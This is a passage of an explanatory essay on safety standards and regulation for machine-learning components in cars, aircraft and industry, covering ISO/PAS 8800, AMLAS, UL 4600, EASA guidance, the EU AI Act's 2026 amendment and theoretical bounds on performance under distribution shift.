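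In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, a car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the software wrongly locates it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, the engineers assigned this hazard no integrity level, partly because the driver is still responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs further assessment because it could cause severe injury and the driver might not be able to prevent it. A developer who looked only at integrity levels would have left this software component out of the safety work.

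The process in ISO/PAS 8800 starts with AI safety requirements. Developers take the component's general task from the analysis of the whole vehicle and turn it into measurable properties. In this case, the task is to use several kinds of sensor to confirm that the car is on a permitted road. Abbaspour and colleagues require the component's accuracy to fall by less than 1 percent when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, and to differ by no more than 2 percent between urban, suburban and rural roads. The component must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If that confidence drops below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down within a tenth of a second.

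Developers also refine the definition of the input space, the range of inputs the component has to handle. This is more specific than the operational design domain. An operational design domain such as "motorways in light rain" describes conditions outside the car, while the input space describes what the network receives, such as camera images with drops on the lens and satellite positions with some error. Two cars with different cameras can share an operational design domain and have different input spaces. If developers find the component cannot meet its requirements in part of the input space, they can restrict where the car may use the feature, add another sensor or change the requirements.

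The requirements for data follow from the requirements for the component. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, design, build, check and maintain a dataset, and they also analyse its safety. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers need to be able to trace each AI safety requirement to the corresponding data requirements and back. If the component has to work on wet rural roads, a reviewer can then check that the training and test data include such roads. These links restore some of the traceability that the aviation committee found missing. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the images that represent it and to the test results, though still not to any particular parameter.

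In the safety analysis, engineers look for errors that could violate a safety requirement and trace their causes. They can use familiar methods such as fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and branch into the combinations of causes that could produce it. When a test fails, the cause may lie in the requirement, the dataset or the design of the model, and each needs a different remedy. For example, if the requirement omits side roads, adding more images of side roads to the dataset will not correct it.

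Developers then use the evidence to argue that the component is safe enough for its role in this vehicle. This assurance argument combines measured results with qualitative reasons, and developers have to keep it up to date after release. Before release, they plan how to monitor the cars, collect data from the road and respond if the risk is higher than expected. If they retrain the component, someone has to approve the new version before it goes back into use.

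Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared car and AI standards against five weaknesses of neural networks. These include poor performance on unfamiliar data and a tendency to give implausible answers with high confidence, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They considered ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but found that the standards still did not fully cover the weaknesses. They compared which subjects the documents address, so their results can't show whether cars developed under ISO/PAS 8800 have fewer accidents, and the document is too recent for much evidence on that.

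### The AMLAS method

Researchers at the University of York developed another supplement, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). AMLAS guides developers in building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They go through six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage they fill in an argument template and collect evidence to support the argument. If a component fails a requirement during verification, they may have to go back to the data.

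AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 overlap in content, but AMLAS is organised around the safety argument and isn't limited to cars. Under AMLAS, developers set requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. For a component that detects skin cancer, an accuracy requirement might be that at least three experts check every label and label doubtful cases as cancer. For an outdoor security camera that runs day and night, completeness means having images of the area from both times.

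The original method assumes supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The component generates its own training data as it acts, usually in a simulator, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. Developers therefore write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and apply the four criteria to the simulator. For example, the simulator must reproduce the real physics accurately and cover the conditions in which the component will work.

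Imrie and colleagues describe a small delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before its energy runs out. It must do so in at least 60 percent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. A third requirement sets a probability of 0.1 for hitting an obstacle. In supervised learning, developers can compare each answer with the right one, but they can't judge this vehicle's safety from a single move, because whether a trip through a damaging zone is acceptable depends on how long it lasts. They have to judge whole sequences of actions, which brings the requirements for the component close to those for the entire vehicle.

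Both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 depend on safety work that they don't cover themselves. Developers using AMLAS assume that the safety requirements they receive are correct and expect the wider safety case to show that they are. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. If the hazard analysis had also missed pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, neither document would have corrected Uber's omission. Developers could still have trained, tested and documented a component that met an incomplete requirement.

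### The draft aviation standard

The committee that wrote the aviation statement of concerns has since been drafting a standard to address those concerns. SAE International calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aiming for June 2026. As of late October 2026 the standard had not been published, and EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

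The details below come from the committee's August 2025 slides on the seventh draft. The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", a defined set of one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the whole set as one unit for assurance. A constituent for detecting runways might contain the trained network and the code that resizes camera images for it. Above the level of the constituent, engineers use the existing standards for aircraft systems. Within it, they follow a new process for data and training, and still apply the usual standards to conventional software and hardware.

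The first issue covers only models that are trained with supervised learning and do not adapt in use. It also limits how serious a failure may be. Aviation's levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Engineers still have to analyse the hazards of the aircraft function, and if the result is level A or B, they can't use the document. The first issue therefore provides no route to approval for a learned component whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Equivalent limits apply to air traffic systems.

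The committee presents the cap as protection against uncertainty about a new technology. The cap also means that the supplement is available first where a mistake would do less damage. The supplement does not settle whether the same methods would be good enough at levels A and B, which include many of the functions for which engineers most need an answer.

The slides also show the committee compromising on what it means for a learned component to be correct. The committee considers a deployed model to be software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it also treats safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some error accepted. On this reading, a "correct" model is one whose errors stay within the agreed limit. This definition is workable but weaker than the usual one for software, where a known wrong output is a defect that someone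 has to fix or justify.

The first issue does not cover human factors or information security. Developers could meet all its objectives and still supply a component whose wrong outputs a pilot tends to follow, or that an attacker can fool. Existing aviation rules on both subjects still apply, and the committee has set up groups to study the additional concerns AI raises. EUROCAE lists a report on each subject, also as a draft due by the end of 2026. Its analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, and the committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue.

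### European aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules at the same time, and they also cover how people work with these systems. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It expects applicants to show that the person has a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system.

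On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal is the first of two stages and was open for comment for three months. The first stage is a general framework. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

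EASA also develops technical guidance in concept papers before turning it into rules. It published the proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to AI that works with explicit symbols and rules, and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

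The concept paper therefore covers much more than the first issue of ED-324, which is limited to supervised models. A manufacturer that wants to use reinforcement learning can consult EASA's proposed guidance but has no finished industry standard that explains how to comply. The two documents differ partly because they have different purposes, since a regulator can explore a technique in a concept paper years before an industry committee agrees on how to assure it.

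### General industry and TS 22440

Factories and other industries that rely directly on IEC 61508 have less guidance. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469 helps them sort uses of AI by the task the AI performs and by how far existing standards can show that this kind of AI is safe. The second criterion produces the three classes described earlier. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from TR 5469 to cars, including its treatment of virtual testing and backup designs, but does not use the classes directly.

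TR 5469 sets no requirements, so an assessor cannot check compliance against it. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, is supposed to supply them. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II software, but the specification's publication is unconfirmed. Until both the specification and the new edition are in force, developers in general industry have to agree with an assessor on how to treat a trained model, much as aircraft manufacturers do with the FAA.

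### Principles without limits

The Chinese state broadcaster CRI reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that current international standards on AI safety in cars contain only general principles and lack detailed rules for automated driving. In September 2026, according to CRI, China's standards authority approved the start of a project for an international standard on the subject. Experts from China and the United States lead the project jointly, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are taking part.

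Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, wants the new standard to turn those principles into measurable criteria, including a maximum failure rate for automated driving that engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. The project also covers the structure of AI systems, datasets, hardware, monitoring and the opacity of large models. It has only just begun, so the criticism of existing standards is currently more developed than the alternative.

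ISO largely agrees with the description. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, it explains that it could not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. On this view, committees need experience with many systems before they can set sensible limits. The history of IEC 61508 supports that view. Its drafters relied on industrial experience, and no comparable record exists for networks that recognise pedestrians.

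Without common limits, Abbaspour and colleagues had to choose their own thresholds for the motorway example, and they presented them as a proof of concept. One requirement is that the component be right at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the component makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits could be close only if a long run of wrong answers counted as a single error, and the requirement doesn't define an error that way. An assessor working from ISO/PAS 8800 would have to decide which limit matters and whether either is strict enough.

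Experience will also accumulate slowly if every company measures something different. If one developer counts wrong classifications per image and another counts wrong decisions per hour, a committee could not combine their results into a limit. The committee could first standardise the measurements, by defining what counts as an error, over what period and in which conditions, and set limits once several years of comparable results are available. That would address part of the Chinese-led project's criticism without requiring anyone to guess a limit now.

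## The view that a different kind of standard is needed

Supporters of a third view argue that harm often comes from how a model, the people around it, the company and the setting interact, so adding clauses to a standard for components leaves much of the risk unaddressed. They think the Tempe case is typical. A maximum error rate for the software would have addressed only part of what went wrong there, and an assessor could have approved the training data without learning anything about Uber's weak supervision of its operators.

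They also think release is too early for developers to finish their safety argument. Streets, vehicles and users change afterwards, so a component can become less safe even if it stays the same. They therefore want companies to argue for the safety of the whole operation and to keep checking that argument while the product is in use.

### Koopman's argument for redefining safety

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the problem to the definition of safety. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles. William Widen teaches law at the University of Miami. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, carmakers list the hazards, reduce the risk from each one until it is acceptable, and consider the car safe. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require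 them to add the risks together. Suppose a car has 200 unrelated hazards, and each would injure someone once in 10 million hours of driving. Each risk might look acceptable alone, but together they would injure someone once every 50,000 hours.

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which ISO 26262 does not, but Koopman and Widen note that its users still assume they can make the specification complete enough before release. Both standards concentrate on dangerous vehicle behaviour, mainly crashes.

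Koopman and Widen describe incidents that don't fit this picture well. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation may stop to avoid a crash and end up blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of interference with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of them harmed a person, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies. Eleven happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. In another incident, robotaxis got stuck on a street after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network.

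Driverless cars also have to enforce their own limits. A pilot decides not to fly into weather the aircraft can't handle, but a driverless car has nobody on board to make that decision. Koopman and Widen argue that the car must refuse to start a trip outside its operational design domain, and must respond safely if conditions change suddenly during the trip. They consider a safety claim that holds only within stated conditions inadequate unless something keeps the car within those conditions.

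Koopman and Widen also reject the test that robotaxi companies prefer, whether their cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. A good average can hide deliberate lawbreaking or a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. One manufacturer had to recall driving software that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen propose definitions that stay close to the existing ones but also cover legal and ethical limits, the enforcement of operating conditions and the car's effects on the people and services around it.

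Some of their examples don't need a new definition. One robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Developers following ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's supplement, could find that fault by checking whether their test data include articulated buses. The blocked fire engine is better evidence for a new definition, since a robotaxi can block a fire engine even when every part of the car meets its requirements. But a definition can be too broad to assess. Koopman and Widen count it as a safety problem if robotaxis draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer. A city could reasonably weigh that effect, but an assessor examining one company's car could hardly test for it.

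### Cummings's conclusions from the highway safety agency

Missy Cummings, an engineer with 20 years' experience designing and testing unmanned systems, agreed in late 2021 to become senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists five conclusions she drew from her time there.

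Her first conclusion is that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, whose mistakes can stay hidden until a crash. Her second is that failures are hard to predict. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints that two Tesla models braked hard for no apparent reason, and the cause was still unknown when she wrote. Her third is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement. In June 2022, a robotaxi from the company Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the robotaxi.

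Cummings's fourth conclusion is that maintaining a model matters as much as building it, and she explains the bus crash as a maintenance failure. According to Cruise, its model estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected correct readings from the car's laser sensor. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses could develop the same problem without any change to its software. Her last conclusion concerns effects on the wider system, such as when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote operations centre and trapped another driver in a traffic jam.

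She wants regulators to set operating boundaries, issue permits and hire people who understand the technology, because she doesn't trust companies to police themselves. Her examples end in mid-2023, so they can't show how often current robotaxis fail. Her points about maintenance and the wider system depend less on crash rates. For example, someone has to plan for a stopped car blocking an ambulance, even if that rarely happens.

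### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 is the main standard built on this view. UL, a US standards organisation, published the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers who use it write a safety case, which contains claims that must be true for the vehicle to be safe, evidence (test results, calculations and records), and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

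UL prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, such as risk analysis, data integrity and the vehicle's whole life cycle. It does not set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk, or require any particular technology. Unlike IEC 61508, it does not recommend methods for each integrity level. Developers can choose their own methods but have to justify them.

Besides the vehicle, the safety case has to cover any infrastructure, service or support process that affects safety. For example, if a robotaxi needs a phone connection to get help from remote staff, its developers have to explain what happens when a concert overloads the network. UL 4600 also highly recommends adding up the risks from all the hazards, which corrects the weakness in the 200-hazard example.

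Under each topic, UL lists prompts, which remind developers to consider particular matters, including unusual road conditions. A prompt about people crossing outside crosswalks would have required Uber to show that its car could handle them or explain why it didn't have to. Prompts help only with problems someone has already thought of. UL therefore calls its lists incomplete, expects developers to add their own items, and warns that meeting all its requirements may still not be enough for an acceptable case.

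After release, developers check the safety case against experience using safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. Examples in Koopman (2021) include how often the car misses an object, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects inspectors find. Suppose the safety case relies on the camera and radar rarely failing together. If the fleet's records show that they often do, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt yet. The developers then have to change the car or the argument. UL planned to update the standard itself about once a year, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

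UL 4600 has a large gap because it excludes the vigilance of human drivers who supervise automation. It therefore offers little help with automation bias, even though supporters of this view often cite failures of supervision. It also leaves the details of information security to other standards. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard gives writers of a safety case latitude to decide what "safe" means.

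UL also allows developers to use UL 4600 together with the older standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a newer specification for automated driving, as a way to fill the gaps that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave. In practice, developers often use the different kind of standard on top of the existing ones.

### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

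The table shows a simplified case for a car that has to stop for pedestrians at crossings. The 50-centimetre requirement is an example that *The missing link* (2021) takes from earlier research, and the other numbers are invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** In daylight on city streets, the car stops for a pedestrian on a crossing. | The car stops if claims B and C are both true. | Claims B and C |
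| **B.** The car stops in time if the detector places the pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position from 40 metres away. | The braking distance, plus a margin for the position error, is under 40 metres. | Calculations and track tests |
| **C.** The detector achieves this for at least 99.9 percent of pedestrians. | Results on test images predict results on the street. | It succeeded for 2,997 of 3,000 pedestrians in the test images. |
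| **D.** Claim C stays true after release. | The company will notice if performance falls and will restrict or update the car. | Records of missed pedestrians, and a procedure for responding |

The argument is weakest at claim C. Claim B rests on physics that engineers can check, but claim C requires them to generalise from the test images to every pedestrian the car will meet. If no test image shows a person pushing a bicycle, the 2,997 successes provide almost no evidence about such people. *The missing link* recommends generalising in this way only in the lowest claims, which the evidence supports directly, and making every step above them strictly logical. Readers can then see where the uncertainty lies, although this does not remove it.

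Claim A also has a less obvious flaw, because it requires the car to stop for a pedestrian while claim C allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in a thousand. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the developers weaken claim A or add another safeguard.

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, found gaps of this kind in a more serious example. They added a step to a pedestrian detector to compensate for imprecise positions, and wrote an argument that the step was effective. When they translated the argument into mathematical statements for a theorem prover, they found that they needed claims and concepts they had left out, which shows that an argument can seem complete to the people who wrote it when it isn't.

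Claim D depends on the company as much as on the detector. Under *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out the York method described earlier, developers should consider which of their assumptions may become invalid in operation, and must show that the system monitors for errors and responds acceptably. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system. Its safety argument has one branch for developing the machine-learning component and another for deploying it. The top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it within its operational design domain. This is narrower than a UL 4600 case, which also has to justify those requirements and cover the rest of the vehicle's operation.

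### From accident scenarios to recorded harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has made a similar case to policymakers. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) divides accidents into three types. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal that differs slightly from what its designers wanted. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

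Arnold and Toner relied mostly on invented scenarios, many based on real incidents. In one, a chemical plant uses a learned model to decide when it is safe to open its exhaust vents. The model works well for months, and the staff come to trust it. A windstorm then disrupts several sensors, but the system keeps reporting that the vents are safe, so the operators leave them open. Elsewhere in the plant, managers start an unscheduled production run for an urgent order, and chlorine escapes towards the city. Better sensors, more sceptical operators or better communication between managers might have prevented the accident. Arnold and Toner recommended that governments help companies share information about accidents, pay for safety research, invest in standards and testing, and cooperate across borders.

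Four years later, CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 reports of real cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection, and identified six ways in which harm comes about. In three of them, people intentionally design a system to do harm, misuse one or attack one. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, which occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in its setting.

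Human oversight can fail badly. A testing organisation used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before declaring a result invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the UK government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the reviewers.

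One of her examples of integration harm is a gunshot detection system that Chicago's police deployed. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and a later evaluation found that officers responded more slowly to emergency calls. A more accurate detector would not have solved that problem, because the police would still have had too few officers for the extra work.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures played a part in 89, more than any other mechanism. This complicates the case for a different kind of standard, because better data, testing and component standards are the obvious remedies for an AI failure. But Hoffmann concludes that each mechanism needs its own response, and that purely technical fixes would miss oversight failures and integration harm in particular. The sample can't show how common each mechanism is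 in the world, because the database depends on journalists, who are more likely to report dramatic cases. Many of the database's incidents also have nothing to do with physical safety.

Hoffmann's recommendations are also firmer than Arnold and Toner's from 2021. They wanted governments to help companies share information, while she wants a mandatory reporting system that collects details of the AI involved. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether an accident came from the model, its users or the setting.

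### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns several of these ideas into law. Its main duties fall on providers, the companies that place high-risk AI systems on the market. High-risk systems include certain products and safety components regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, and systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. The act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

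Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and update the analysis with data collected after release. Finally, they must consider users' likely training and the context in which they will probably use the system. This last duty could cover some cases of missing context, if the provider anticipates the situation.

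Under Article 14, providers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

Article 15 covers brittleness by requiring an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system and its surroundings, for example by adding backups. The article doesn't specify how accurate a pedestrian detector must be, or how far its performance may fall in fog.

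### What the harmonised standards do

Harmonised standards are meant to supply such detail. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if it approves, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission says authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may use other methods, but they do not get that presumption. Because a private committee's text gains legal force this way, the Ombudsman asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the process was for AI.

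The first standard written for the act is EN 18286:2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) explains that it covers the quality management system required by Article 17, meaning the procedures a provider uses to control development, documentation and maintenance. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that EN 18286 has a narrower purpose than ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

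EN 18286 fits the third view well in one respect, because it covers the organisation as well as the model. But a provider can follow its procedures and still need separate evidence that the system is robust, for example that a detector works in fog. CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as one part of a series and leaves risk management, cybersecurity and logging to the other standards.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

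*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly on the grounds that the standards and the national authorities that have to enforce the act were late. The duties move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in its *AI Act* (2026). The wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15 is unchanged.

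The amendment also changes how the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to machinery. A manufacturer that used a neural network to keep hands away from the rotating blade described earlier would have had to meet them directly. Now the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards under that regulation are ready, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement, in which the Commission takes the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes each industry's rules. The AI Act therefore applies to many of the products in this debate through existing safety law.

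Other Annex I products, including medical devices, remain directly under the act. The Commission can limit particular duties where a product's own safety law gives at least equivalent protection. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. It excludes AI used only for convenience, performance or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger people or, under the general definition, property. Software that steers a machine would still count, even if its purpose is to save time. Regulators may have to decide whether a functional insufficiency counts as a "failure".

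Cummings's point about maintenance also points to a weakness in the amendment. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption suits products whose risk changes only when their design does. But a learned component can become less reliable because its surroundings change, and the exemption gives its maker a reason not to redesign it.

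### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to traditional safety cases is that they take a lot of time and money. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, and add that critics think safety cases slow innovation. Engineers build them by hand, and the documents become inconsistent when the system changes quickly. Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, propose templates that divide a case into requirements, testing and use after release. Software can then turn the completed templates into diagrams. This should make a case cheaper to write and update, but developers would still have to pay for the test drives and labelled data that support it.

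Critics make the same complaint about the AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time. The EU reduced some of the burden, for instance by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documents, but kept the underlying duties to preserve the level of protection.

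A second objection is that people write safety cases to reach the conclusion they want. Chen and colleagues note that developers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. A company that has paid for a fleet of cars has a reason to find its own evidence convincing. One reply is Assurance 2.0, a method that requires developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For the pedestrian detector, a defeater could be that the test images include nobody pushing a bicycle. The developers would have to answer it with evidence or openly accept the remaining risk.

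Defeaters are useful only if someone seriously looks for them, and Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias among the method's unsolved problems. UL's prompts help because people outside the developer's company wrote them. An independent assessor can help more, especially one who can add defeaters the developer would prefer to leave out.

The last objection is that committees are writing standards before researchers know how to assure learned components. The European railway committee gave this reason for adding no requirements. Hoffmann accepts that there are few agreed techniques, but points out that without legal requirements developers can ignore even the safety practices that exist. UL 4600 avoids part of the problem because it requires a justified argument rather than a fixed threshold, so developers can change their methods as research advances.

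That reply is less convincing for harmonised standards. A poor method in a UL 4600 case weakens one company's argument, and an assessor can reject that argument. If a harmonised standard contained the same method, the system of every company that followed the standard would be legally presumed to meet the requirement. The Commission can refuse to cite an inadequate standard, but providers would then have to show compliance without it. A lack of standards has already delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems once.

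## Can performance outside the training conditions be bounded?

To fill the gap that the EU AI Act leaves, a committee could limit how far a detector's performance may fall in fog, but engineers would first need a way to show in advance that a component will stay within that limit. Mathematical guarantees of this kind are possible only under assumptions that engineers usually cannot check on a road or in a hospital ward. Engineers can still get useful bounds for conditions they have measured separately.

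### Two error rates and a bound that connects them

When developers test a component on images held back from training, they estimate its average error under the training distribution, P. This is the mix of inputs and right answers from which they drew their data. What matters for safety is the average error under Q, the mix that the component meets in use. If f is the component, x an input, y the right answer and E an average, the two quantities are

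error in training conditions: R_P(f) = E over (x, y) from P of loss( f(x), y )

error in use: R_Q(f) = E over (x, y) from Q of loss( f(x), y )

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. A larger test set from P gives a more precise estimate of R_P but adds no information about R_Q unless engineers know something that links the two.

The best-known link comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered components that answer yes or no, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

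R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d + s + λ, where s = 4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

| Term | What it is | What engineers need to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| R_P(f) | The component's error rate in training conditions | Labelled test data, which they have |
| ½d | The largest difference between the two sets of conditions in how often two classifiers of the same type disagree | Unlabelled inputs from the place of use |
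| s | An allowance for estimating d from m inputs in each set of conditions, where v measures how flexible this type of classifier is | A very large m if the classifier is flexible |
| λ | The lowest total of the two error rates that any single classifier of this type could achieve | Right answers for inputs from the place of use |

If the four terms were 1, 15, 2 and 3 percent, the component would be wrong on at most 21 percent of inputs in use. For a neural network, the bound is rarely this tight. Suppose one setting of the network's parameters makes it answer yes to every night image and no to every day image, and another makes it always answer no. The two settings give the same answer on every day image and different answers on every night image. If a car's network is trained by day and used at night, ½d is then 100 percent, so the bound permits any error rate, even if the network would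 work well in the dark.

Making the allowance s small would also take an impractical number of images. If v were 40 million, as large as the number of parameters in a medium-sized network, engineers would need nearly four trillion images from each set of conditions to bring s down to 10 percent.

The last term, λ, is the hardest to measure. It is small when a single classifier could do well in both the training conditions and the new ones, and large when the right answers change, for example because two hospitals define a disease differently and so label the same patient record differently. Ben-David and colleagues call their bound relative rather than absolute because it depends on how well the best such classifier would do.

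Engineers cannot fully sample Q for real roads before release, because it includes next winter's weather and vehicles that nobody has built yet. A hospital can sample Q more easily by collecting records from its own patients before it starts using a model. But it needs correct labels for those patients to measure λ, and if it has them, it can measure the model's error in use directly and no longer needs the bound.

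### What later theory adds

Stavropoulos (2026) tightened a bound of this type in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Developers normally train a classifier to make as few errors as possible on the training data. In Stavropoulos's method, they instead train it so that its disagreement with every other classifier of the same type is no larger than that classifier's own error. This removes the training error from the bound, apart from a small tolerance, but leaves λ and a measure of how much the inputs have changed. Earlier researchers had proved that λ is unavoidable in the worst case, and Stavropoulos notes that people generally cannot estimate it without correct answers for data from the setting where the classifier is used.

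In a related line of research, the training procedure can stop without producing a component when it cannot certify that performance will carry over. This would suit safety work, but it requires a lot of computation even for simple components. For a rule that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, the known method takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n^(1/ε²), where n is the number of inputs and ε is the permitted extra error. With 100 inputs and an extra error of 10 percent, that expression equals 10²⁰⁰. The certificate still includes λ.

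Developers could instead let a component give several answers, enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. But *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without right answers from the place of use or an assumption that replaces them, any method that guarantees a 95 percent rate for every possible Q must in some cases return, on average, at least 95 percent of the possible answers. In those cases, a detector that distinguishes 20 kinds of road user would list an average of at least 19 of them, which would not help a car decide whether to brake.

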